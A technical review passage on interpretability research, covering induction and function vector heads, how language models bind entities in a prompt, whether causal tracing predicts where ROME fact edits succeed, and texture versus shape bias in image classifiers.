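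Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, object that ablation studies show how much a component matters but not how it contributes. They divide few-shot learning into recognising the set of possible answers and learning which answer goes with which input. This distinction helps to interpret the function vector score. Shuffling the examples' answers leaves the possible answers visible but hides which input each belongs to, so a high score probably reflects learning these pairings more than recognising the possible answers. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* proposes a similar division for answering questions from supplied documents, with some heads specialising in the task and others in retrieving the answer.

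### A disagreement about mechanism or about words

Much of the dispute was about what "in-context learning" means. Olsson and colleagues relied mainly on the fall in loss over a long text, and by that measure induction heads still matter more in most of the models Yin and Steinhardt tested. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the most important reason for the conflicting conclusions. But Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot performance and still credited induction heads, so there was also a disagreement about mechanism that a shared definition would not have resolved. The ablations that spared heads that were both induction and function vector heads offer an explanation for it.

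Models use induction heads to continue patterns already in the prompt, but larger models rely mainly on function vector heads for few-shot tasks. Function vector heads don't require a surge of induction heads to develop, though weaker induction may still help them form.

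## Retrieving paired items from a prompt: by position, by word or by pointer

To answer "Ann loves pie, Tim loves jam. Who loves pie?", a language model must track which name goes with which food, which researchers call binding. Until recently, the main view was that models find the answer by its position in the list. Pie is in the first pair, so the answer is the first name. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested this view against two rivals, retrieval by word and retrieval by pointer, using prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different word. They found that models combine all three mechanisms in long lists.

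### The case for position

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that a model gives each pair an abstract label, called a binding ID. "Ann" and "pie" would carry the first ID, and "Tim" and "jam" the second. To answer a question about pie, the model would find the name with the same ID.

They estimated the difference between the two IDs by averaging activations over many prompts, so that the effects of particular words cancelled out. They then used this difference to swap IDs in Meta's LLaMA 30B, on prompts about two people who live in the capitals of two countries. Swapping the countries' IDs should make the model give each person the other's city, and accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the people's IDs as well should undo the change, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no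 effect.

These IDs don't record where a word is in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information used by attention, so that the two names seemed to trade places, the model's answers hardly changed. But *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found directions in the activations that mainly encode an item's order in the list and affect which items the model binds together. "Position" in this dispute therefore means whether an item is first, second or third in the list.

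Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found more evidence for retrieval by position, using stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story, the first drink was beer and the second was coffee, which was the right answer. A second story reversed the order of the characters and changed the drinks, so that the right answer was tea, the first drink. The researchers copied the last token's activations from the second story into the first. When they copied from late layers of Llama 3 70B, the output became "tea", because the model had already retrieved the answer to the second story. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it became "beer", the first drink in the first story and the wrong answer for both. The activations in those layers evidently carried the information "first", which the model used to look up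 a drink.

This was a fair test, because a model that looked up the character's name would have kept answering "coffee". But both studies used lists of at most two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that in earlier work with seven groups of items, the positional account predicted models' behaviour poorly.

Feng and Steinhardt argued informally that only binding IDs were compatible with their main results, but they also found a task where the model used a different mechanism. In a multiple-choice test, a 13-billion-parameter model seemed to store each option's letter directly with the option's text.

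### Looking up a word or following a pointer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three mechanisms, which differ in what the model carries to the end of the prompt to find the answer.

- The positional mechanism carries the place of the group in the list.
- The lexical mechanism carries the word in the question and finds the item paired with it.
- The reflexive mechanism carries a pointer to the answer itself, and uses it to find that word in the list.

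The reflexive mechanism is useful in models that read from left to right, though it seems roundabout. In "Ann loves pie", the activations at "pie" can include information about Ann, but those at "Ann" can't include information about pie because it comes later. To answer "What does Ann love?", the model can look for a food whose activations include information about Ann. It can't search the names this way to answer "Who loves pie?". Instead, it can store a pointer to Ann at "pie", retrieve the pointer when the question mentions pie, and follow it to her name.

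### Giving each mechanism its own word

The main experiment used activation patching, with two prompts that contain the same names and foods in different arrangements.

1. The original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The answer is "tea".
2. The counterfactual prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The answer is "pie".
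3. The researchers run the model on both prompts and copy the last token's activations at one layer from the counterfactual run into the original one.
4. They let the model finish and record which food it names.

Ann is second in the counterfactual prompt but first in the original, where pie belongs to Pete. The copied activations should therefore lead to a different food under each mechanism.

| Information the model uses | Value in the counterfactual | Match in the original | Predicted output |
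|---|---|---|---|
| Position | second group | Joe loves jam | jam |
| Word in the question | Ann | Ann loves ale | ale |
| Pointer to the answer | pie | Pete loves pie | pie |
| Nothing from the copied activations | none | Tim loves tea | tea |

An output of "pie" is ambiguous, because the copied activations might already contain the answer instead of a pointer to it. To check this, the researchers changed the counterfactual answer to a word that wasn't in the original prompt, such as "cod". A copied answer should make the model output "cod", but a copied pointer would have nothing to point to. Gemma 2 2B did not output the new word when activations were copied at the layer they had chosen. It did at the next layer, which also shows that the model can output a word that isn't in the list.

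Experiments that block attention also support the distinction. If the model needs a pointer, the "pie" in the question has to get it by attending to the "pie" in the list. Blocking that attention in the relevant layers cut accuracy to 6%. The lexical mechanism doesn't need this step because the question already contains the word. In a case where that mechanism was available, accuracy stayed at 90% even when the question word could not attend to any item in the list.

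### The ends and the middle of a list

The study covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the ten tasks, one about which box holds an object and one about musicians, and two models did all ten. In most tasks each group had three items, as in "John performed rock music on the piano". The lists had up to 20 groups.

The positional mechanism dominated when the copied position was near either end of the list. In the middle of a 20-group list, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's outputs, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered more. There, the model relied more on the reflexive mechanism (the pointer) when the answer was the first item in its group and more on the lexical mechanism (the word) when it was the last, as the left-to-right argument predicts.

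Many of the remaining outputs matched none of the three predictions. Most of these came from groups close to the copied position, so the model seems to have only an approximate record of position in the middle of a long list. This imprecision increased with the number of groups. To test whether the extra text caused this, the researchers padded shorter lists to the length of the 20-group list, and the patterns hardly changed.

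### Predicting the whole distribution

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in a formula. If the copied activations point to group p by position, group l by word and group r by pointer, the score for the candidate in group i is

w<sub>P</sub> × N(i; p, σ) + w<sub>L</sub> × [i = l] + w<sub>R</sub> × [i = r].

N is a bell curve centred on p with width σ, and each square bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The width depends on p, while w<sub>L</sub> and w<sub>R</sub> depend on l and r. The researchers fitted these values to 70% of the 8,000 possible combinations of p, l and r, and used the rest for validation and testing. They scored the predictions by their similarity to the model's average output probabilities, where 1 means identical.

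| Account, for Gemma 2 2B on the music task | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms, blurred position | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three mechanisms, exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Word and pointer only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

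The full formula scores 0.95 and exact position scores 0.44, which is worse than treating every group as equally likely. The 0.44 overstates how badly the positional view does, because exact position puts all the probability on one word and the measure penalises near misses heavily. With blurring allowed, position alone averages about 0.76. The gap between 0.76 and 0.95 is better evidence for the other two mechanisms than the gap between 0.44 and 0.95.

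The 0.95 also describes averages over many patched runs, so it doesn't mean the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. It doesn't describe ordinary prompts either, where all three mechanisms point to the same word. When the researchers arranged for position to indicate the same answer as the word or the pointer, the model consistently gave that answer.

### Longer and more natural text

To move closer to ordinary writing, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler such as "this is a known fact" between the groups and tested Gemma 2 2B on the boxes task. The mixture of mechanisms changed little as the prompt grew to about ten times its original length. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and positional information became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, the model had almost no positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest that this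 may help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

They also varied the wording, for example by mixing "is stored in box" with "ended up in box", and the results for two models did not change. These tests are still far from natural text. The filler deliberately contained nothing to bind, whereas a real document would keep introducing people and objects that could be confused with those in the question.

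### Why a two-way test can miss a mixture

Some patching experiments can't separate these mechanisms. Suppose both prompts contain "Ann loves pie, Tim loves jam", but the question is about what Ann loves in the original and what Tim loves in the counterfactual. After patching, position, word and pointer all predict "jam", so even a perfect result wouldn't favor any of them.

The stories about drinks separated the two explanations better, because position predicted "beer" and the character's name predicted "coffee". But the model would also output "coffee" if the patch did nothing. A model that followed position in 60% of runs and the name in 40% would therefore give the same results as a purely positional model with a patch that failed 40% of the time. Prakash and colleagues found a consistent switch to "beer", so their conclusion holds for their short stories, but the ambiguity would have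 mattered in a longer list.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a similar test with two pairs. The researchers swap averaged ID vectors and check whether the answer flips to the other pair's. A flip is good evidence that the model uses IDs, because the vectors come from prompts with different words. If the answer doesn't flip, the model may be using the word or a pointer, or the edit may be too weak.

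An experiment can distinguish three mechanisms from one another and from a failed patch only if each of the four cases predicts a different output. If all four outputs are to come from the list, the list needs at least four groups. It also helps to report results by position, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did. A single average over all 20 groups would have shown a mixture of mechanisms, but not that position dominates at the ends of the list.

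### Models that handle position differently

These nine models all use rotary position embedding (RoPE) in every layer, which makes attention sensitive to the distance between tokens. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the experiment on 22 models with 20 groups. Thirteen of the 22 use standard RoPE. The other nine are hybrids that treat position differently in different layers, and some of them omit RoPE from the layers that can attend to the whole text.

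Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in every standard model, and either the word or the pointer was the most common in every hybrid. Enouen and Galhotra divide the number of positional outputs by the combined number of lexical (word) and reflexive (pointer) outputs. This ratio was at least 0.59 in standard models and at most 0.53 in hybrids, so only a small gap separates the groups. Position outnumbered the other two mechanisms combined in only four models.

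The ratio also ignores outputs that match none of the mechanisms. In nine of the 22 models, these were more common than the outputs of any single mechanism. If they are mostly near misses on position, as in the earlier study, the ratio understates the models' use of position. Counting all of them as positional would raise the hybrid SmolLM3 from 0.49 to about 1.56 and the standard Llama 3.1 8B from 0.59 to about 1.27, and the ratio would no longer cleanly separate hybrid from standard models. Classifying these outputs by their distance from the copied position would show how much of the difference is real.

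Enouen and Galhotra give better evidence that architecture matters by comparing three versions of a 665-million-parameter model trained with the same settings. The ratio was 0.30 with RoPE and full attention in every layer, 0.40 when half the layers could attend only to nearby tokens, and 0.14 when the remaining full-attention layers also had no RoPE. A probe could read an item's place in the list with 94.8% accuracy from the first version and 82.7% from the third. The paired word was almost perfectly readable in all three.

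From this result, they predicted that a model that relies on words should have trouble when the words are similar. To test this, they hid four numbers in a long text, each labelled with four words, and asked for one of the numbers. When the labels shared no words, the standard version scored 97.0% and the version without RoPE in its full-attention layers scored 88.2%. When they shared two words, the scores fell to 84.6% and 57.4%. The intermediate version's score also fell, to 75.4%, although it doesn't rely more on words than the standard version, so the change of mechanism can't be the only reason for such declines.

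*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) defends the positional explanation, arguing that models find stated facts by their order of mention and that the representations of later facts crowd together. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead found the crowding in the middle of the list, with the last groups easy to tell apart.

### What a fourth mechanism would look like

A fourth mechanism could show up as a pattern in the outputs that the three known mechanisms don't explain. Near misses on position should cluster around the copied position, while outputs from a fourth mechanism should cluster elsewhere. Enouen and Galhotra found that nearly half the outputs of two models with a different kind of attention matched none of the three mechanisms, and they raise the possibility of another one. The size of that share is weak evidence on its own, because the share was 43% even for Qwen3 1.7B, a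 small model with standard attention.

A fourth mechanism could also go unnoticed if it made the same prediction as one of the known three. For example, a model might find Ann's group by using stored information that it comes after Joe's. In the four-group example, the group after Joe's in the original is Pete's, so this mechanism would predict "pie" and count as reflexive. In a longer list where the other groups kept their places, it would usually count as positional. Shuffling those groups would reveal it. *Slot Machines* (2026) gives some reason to look for such a mechanism. It found that single tokens carry information about the previous entity as well as the current one, though models can't always use it.

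The positional mechanism may be two mechanisms, one that counts from the start of the list and one that counts from the end. That would fit its strength at both ends. The two counts always pick out the same group when both prompts have the same number of groups, so researchers would need to pair prompts with different numbers of groups to separate the two mechanisms.

Another approach is to remove the known signals. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) isolates the parts of attention that represent order and word identity, and edits either or both. If a model still found the right item when neither signal could help, and a pointer could not explain it, another mechanism would have to be responsible.

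The verdict for the RoPE models in the 2025 study is mixed, in the sense defined earlier. Position is enough to explain retrieval from very short lists and from the ends of longer ones, but in the middle of longer lists these models also use the word and the pointer. It is not yet known whether they use other mechanisms as well.

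## Stored facts: whether edits work best where tracing points

A capable language model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to find where a model recalls such facts, and concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network store them. They then rewrote individual facts by editing one of those layers. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work best at the layer where tracing finds the strongest effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction and found almost no connection between a layer's tracing effect and how well edits there worked. Researchers have since disputed whether the fault lies with tracing, with editing as a test, or with the idea that a fact has one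 location.

### Tracing a fact

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which the researcher corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings. In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, adding noise to "Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the clean activation at one token and one layer, and the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is that activation's tracing effect.

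Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of where restoring a clean activation helps recover the right answer. Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single activation recovered up to 8.7 of those points.

Restoring activations had large effects at the last token of the prompt in the late layers and at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. The first effect is unsurprising because the model is about to answer there. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. When the researchers froze the MLPs in their corrupted state, restoring activations in the lowest layers stopped helping, so the recovery evidently depends on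 MLPs in higher layers.

They proposed that middle MLP layers take in the subject's name and add the subject's known properties to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### An editing method based on the hypothesis

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes only W, the second matrix in one MLP layer. It treats W as a memory that returns a value when given a key. ROME changes the model's stored location for the Space Needle to Paris as follows.

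1. It computes a key k by averaging the activations that enter W at the last token of "Space Needle", over 50 short random lead-in texts.
2. It searches for a value v, an output of the layer that makes the model answer "Paris" while disturbing its completions of "Space Needle is a" as little as possible.
3. It replaces W with W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk) and C is a matrix that summarises how the layer's keys usually vary together.

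The new matrix returns exactly v for the key k. For another key k′, the output changes by Λ multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′, which is small if the two keys have little in common. The edit should therefore change where the model places the Space Needle without changing where it places other landmarks.

Meng and colleagues tested this with CounterFact, a dataset of false statements for a model to adopt. The table shows their results for GPT-J. The first two scores are the share of cases in which the model gives the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one. The third is the share of cases in which the true answer remains more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

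| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

In GPT-2 XL, edits carried over to paraphrases best when made at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. Tracing effects had peaked at the same token, at layer 15. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

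### Testing the link one fact at a time

That agreement is between averages. If the middle layers suit edits to every fact, the averages can match even when an individual fact's tracing peak doesn't predict where editing it works best. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing for each of 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already knew. For many of these facts, tracing peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range edited by ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers.

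They applied ROME at nine layers, from the first to the last, and gave each edit a rewrite score, which is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. The correlation between rewrite score and tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%.

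Nearly all of the 94.7% comes from the gap between the last layer and the rest, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested. The figure therefore doesn't show that editors must choose the layer carefully. Such high scores also leave little variance for tracing to explain, but tracing accounted for only about 2% of the variance that the layer left unexplained. It did little better on paraphrased prompts, a harder measure, where the layer explained 27.9% of the variance in scores and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%.

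The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when the researchers located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. Tracing added 0.2 percentage points for the 74 facts that seem to be stored in only a few layers, which should be the easiest case for the prediction.

This counts more against a common assumption about editing than against the original hypothesis, because Meng and colleagues had conjectured that the middle layers are interchangeable. But ROME also rewrote facts at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J, which are not middle layers.

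### Editing tasks closer to tracing

Inserting a false fact may be the wrong task to compare with tracing. Hase and colleagues designed four other tasks and tested each with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. Their example prompt was "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column shows how much variance tracing explained beyond the choice of layer, using the highest figure among the four editing methods.

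| Task | Aim of the edit | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Restore the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely although the subject is noisy | 3.2 points |

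Fact forcing has little practical use, but it is the editing task closest in design to causal tracing. Even so, adding the tracing results raised the explained variance in edit success only from 63.4% to 66.6%. The failure on fact erasure is more informative, because removing a fact should depend on where it is stored.

### Wrong place, passing traffic or override

There are at least three ways to read these results.

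- Tracing gives the wrong location, and the model stores the fact somewhere else.
- Tracing shows where information about the fact passes on its way to the answer, which need not be where the weights hold it.
- An edit can override a fact from almost any layer, so its success doesn't test where the fact was.

Hase and colleagues lean towards the last two. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", and that tracing and editing answer different questions. An override is plausible because a large enough addition to the residual stream at one layer can outweigh what the other layers contribute. ROME also searches for a value that produces the new answer, so it is almost guaranteed to succeed on the edited prompt.

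Some evidence suggests that tracing finds the path a model takes to an answer rather than where the fact is stored. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing put the Space Needle's city at layer 18 for "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and at layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". For the Eiffel Tower and Paris, three wordings gave layers 16, 12 and 20. Rewording a prompt shouldn't change where a fact is stored, but it might change the path to the answer. These are only two facts, though, and some of the variation could be measurement error. Researchers usually restore five or ten adjacent MLP layers at once, and Hase and colleagues found that changing the size of this window shifts the layers where the tracing effect peaks.

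Tracing was of some use for editing. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and Hase and colleagues accept that ROME works better there than at other tokens.

### The same methods applied to grammar

The hypothesis about middle layers is one version of the knowledge neuron thesis, which holds that MLP weights store facts in a kind of lookup table. Another version, from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai and colleagues, 2022), holds that two to five neurons store each fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies both approaches to grammar as well as facts.

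A search for knowledge neurons in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron made words like "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely. That word isn't plural but often precedes plural nouns, so the neuron seems to track which words occur together. Grammar was as sharply localised as facts, and in the same layers. Yet zeroing the neurons lowered the model's accuracy on grammar by at most 5.2 percentage points.

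ROME was much more effective on the prompt used for the edit, with success rates above 96% on facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, but its edits often failed to carry over to related prompts. After one edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights store patterns of word use, which they don't count as knowledge.

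The Ottawa example is weak evidence for this. Meng and colleagues had already said that ROME edits a fact in only one direction and that the reverse statement needs a separate edit, so the model may store the two separately. One of the symmetry tests also requires the edited model to prefer "Canada" to "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of", although the edit did not change Italy's capital.

The toothache example is more damaging. ROME computes its key from the subject's wording, so "tooth pain" produces a different key from "toothache". The model answered correctly for both wordings before the edit, and it still did for "tooth pain" afterwards. Some of what supports the original answer must therefore have survived the edit, as the override reading predicts.

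Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about tracing but reject their suggestion that understanding a mechanism may not help anyone change it. They think editors need to understand the whole circuit, including attention, whereas ROME changes only the MLP part.

### Edits that survive a different question

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localisation does help if it identifies the right stage of the computation. Causal tracing looks for parts that affect the final answer, so they expected it to favour those that extract a fact and put it in the form the question requires. They instead target fact lookup, the earlier stage in which MLP layers add a subject's properties to its representation.

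To find the lookup layers for athletes and their sports, they trained probes to read the sport from the activations and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then assigned 16 or 64 athletes to a different sport by fine-tuning only the chosen parts of the model. They did this in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, and gave the main localisation methods equal numbers of trainable parameters.

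The edits differed most when the researchers asked about the athletes in another way or tried to undo the change.

- On multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere.
- Retraining on the true sports of half the athletes recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information about the other half when the edit had followed causal tracing. It recovered about 20% when the edit had targeted the lookup layers.
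- After edits guided by tracing, probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly in early layers. They could do so much less often after lookup edits.

So a model can give the new answer while its early layers still carry the old one. This supports the view that tracing finds where information passes, at least for these athletes. The probe result is the least independent of the three results, because Guo and colleagues also used probes to choose the lookup layers.

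Lookup edits did not have a clear advantage in every test. When the researchers changed every athlete in a sport to golf, most methods did about equally well, with lookup edits slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions. On CounterFact, lookup edits again held up best on multiple-choice questions, but retraining recovered almost nothing after any kind of edit.

Lookup edits may also do well because they come early enough to affect many later layers. Guo and colleagues found that these edits did better than edits to randomly chosen MLP parts, but editing equally large blocks of layers just before and after the lookup stage would control better for depth.

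None of this contradicts the 2023 result. Guo and colleagues also found that edits guided by causal tracing were often no better than updating the whole model. They used a different localisation method and a harder test, and they didn't ask whether each fact has its own best layer.

### Editing methods in 2026

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work confirmed the weak link between tracing and edit success in more models, and it chooses layers by their gradients instead. *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to choose which layers to edit in each of six models, and *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to divide an edit between layers. In GPT-J, tracing peaked in layers 2 to 4 for the formula or description of a rule and in layers 13 to 15 for instances of the rule.

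Direct comparisons give mixed results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. In one, LLaDA, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success across layers was 0.98. In the other, Dream, it was 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had declined. Two other localisation methods agreed with tracing in Dream, so the low correlation is unlikely to be due to a quirk of tracing. The 0.98 correlation is across layers rather than individual facts, so it is compatible with what Hase and colleagues found.

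For models that handle images as well as text, using tracing to choose which layers to edit seems to have little practical benefit. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) edited Gemma 3 at the layers chosen by tracing and at the last three layers. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time at the traced layers and 94.8% at the last three. The traced layers scored about four points better on one measure of generalisation and about two points worse on a measure of side effects.

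### When a successful edit is evidence

A successful ROME edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored, because the edit would probably have succeeded at another layer too. Suppose, for illustration, that a ROME edit succeeds 99% of the time at the layer that stores the fact and 96% of the time at any other. If the chosen layer has a 50% chance of being the right one, a success raises this to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.96), or about 51%. The vector edits to Othello-GPT's stored board were much better evidence, because the rival account gave no reason to expect them to work.

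This also explains a disagreement about method. Hase and colleagues doubt that editing can confirm a claim about localisation, while Guo and colleagues propose editing as a way to compare interpretability methods. Changing the answer to one prompt is too easy a test to distinguish between locations. Multiple-choice questions and retraining are harder tests, and in the experiments on athletes, edits at some locations passed them while edits at others failed.

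Researchers could repeat the fact-by-fact comparison with those harder tests, checking whether tracing effects or a measure of fact lookup predicts the best layer to edit for each fact. If either did, individual facts would have locations that matter for editing. If neither did, the model could still have a lookup stage shared across facts, but the idea that each fact has its own location that editors can use would be wrong.

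In GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, the layer where tracing peaks for a fact doesn't show where to edit it. The middle MLP layers probably help to recall facts. The dispute has narrowed to whether any particular layer stores a given fact, which is still unknown.

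## Image classifiers: texture or shape

A convolutional neural network (CNN) recognises objects by sliding small filters across an image and combining their outputs over many layers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. When shown images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, all four usually went by the texture. This contradicted the long-held assumption that such networks recognise objects mainly by shape. Other researchers built on the result for almost seven years. Then, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reported that these networks depend mostly on local shape. Researchers now dispute how to test the networks as much as what the networks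 rely on.

### Why photographs fit both accounts

According to the shape account, early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers recognise the object from its parts. Visualisations of the later layers often highlighted object parts, which seemed to support this. According to the texture account, a network mostly adds up evidence from surface patterns such as fur, regardless of how the pieces fit together. This would explain why networks could still classify images after researchers had destroyed their overall shape, and why they did badly on sketches.

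A photograph of a cat contains both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so the shape and texture accounts both predict the answer "cat". A network could classify many photographs by texture alone. Brendel and Bethge's BagNets, which use only small patches of an image, included the right category among their top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs when the patches were nine pixels wide. But this doesn't show that an ordinary network works the same way.

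Geirhos and colleagues first tried removing the texture from images. Networks recognised black silhouettes much less often than people did, and the gap was even larger for line drawings. As the researchers point out, the networks had never seen such images in training, so they might have failed because the images were unfamiliar rather than because the images lacked texture.

### Setting one cue against the other

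They therefore made cue-conflict images, which keep more of the look of a photograph but give contradictory evidence.

1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 images of textures, three per category.
2. They used only images that all four networks classified correctly.
3. They combined the two sets with style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. One result has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant.
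4. They made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these the two categories were the same, which left 1,200 with a conflict.

For the image of a cat with elephant skin, the shape account predicts that the network will answer "cat" and the texture account predicts "elephant". Images like this have no single right answer, unlike those made by pasting text or objects into a picture to fool a network.

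Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Suppose a network classifies 100 cue-conflict images, and its answers match the shape 12 times, the texture 48 times and neither 40 times. Its shape bias is 12 / (12 + 48) = 20%, which excludes the 40 answers that match neither.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
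| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Larger and smaller networks gave similar results, as did one trained on a different collection of photographs. People still showed a substantial shape bias when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore the shapes and name the textures.

In another control, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of a different object and placed them on a white background. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these images, which the researchers consider harder to interpret because they don't separate shape from texture cleanly. But this was their only conflict experiment in which the texture did not also fill the background, and the filled background later became one of the main objections to the other experiments.

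### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks use texture because texture alone is enough to classify ImageNet photographs. If so, a network trained on images with uninformative textures should learn to use shape. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and trained a ResNet-50 on the repainted images. Its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% after training on the original photographs.

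The repainting removed most of the useful local information. On the same top-five measure, a BagNet limited to nine-pixel patches scored only 10.0% on the repainted images, while a full ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. The prediction therefore succeeded, which shows that a network with the ResNet-50 design need not prefer texture. The 81% may be somewhat inflated, because the network was retrained on repainted images and the test images were also repainted, though by a different algorithm.

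The retrained network was also more robust to noise, changes in contrast and most other distortions, but less robust to blur. Geirhos and colleagues describe this robustness as unexpected, so it doesn't count as a prediction. Results on a standard benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption make it doubtful that shape bias caused the robustness.

| Training images for ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet | Corruption error (lower is better) |
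|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then originals again | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The network with the 81% shape bias (second row) was slightly less robust on this benchmark than the ordinary network. The improvement came from mixing the two kinds of image in training. Greater variety in the training data could explain it without any change in the use of shape, and Burgert and colleagues cite later work that found restyled images can improve robustness independently of shape bias.

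### The effect of ordinary training choices

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked which part of ordinary training produces the preference for texture over shape. Researchers usually train image classifiers on random crops of each photograph, which often cut off part of the object's outline. Training on the centre of each photograph instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%.

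Altering the colours of the training images, blurring them and adding noise also raised shape bias. Combining these changes with larger crops and longer training raised it to 62.2%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%. Replacing the convolutions with attention made little difference to shape bias (20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a matched CNN). So the training images matter much more than the use of convolution, which agrees with Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion from the repainted photographs.

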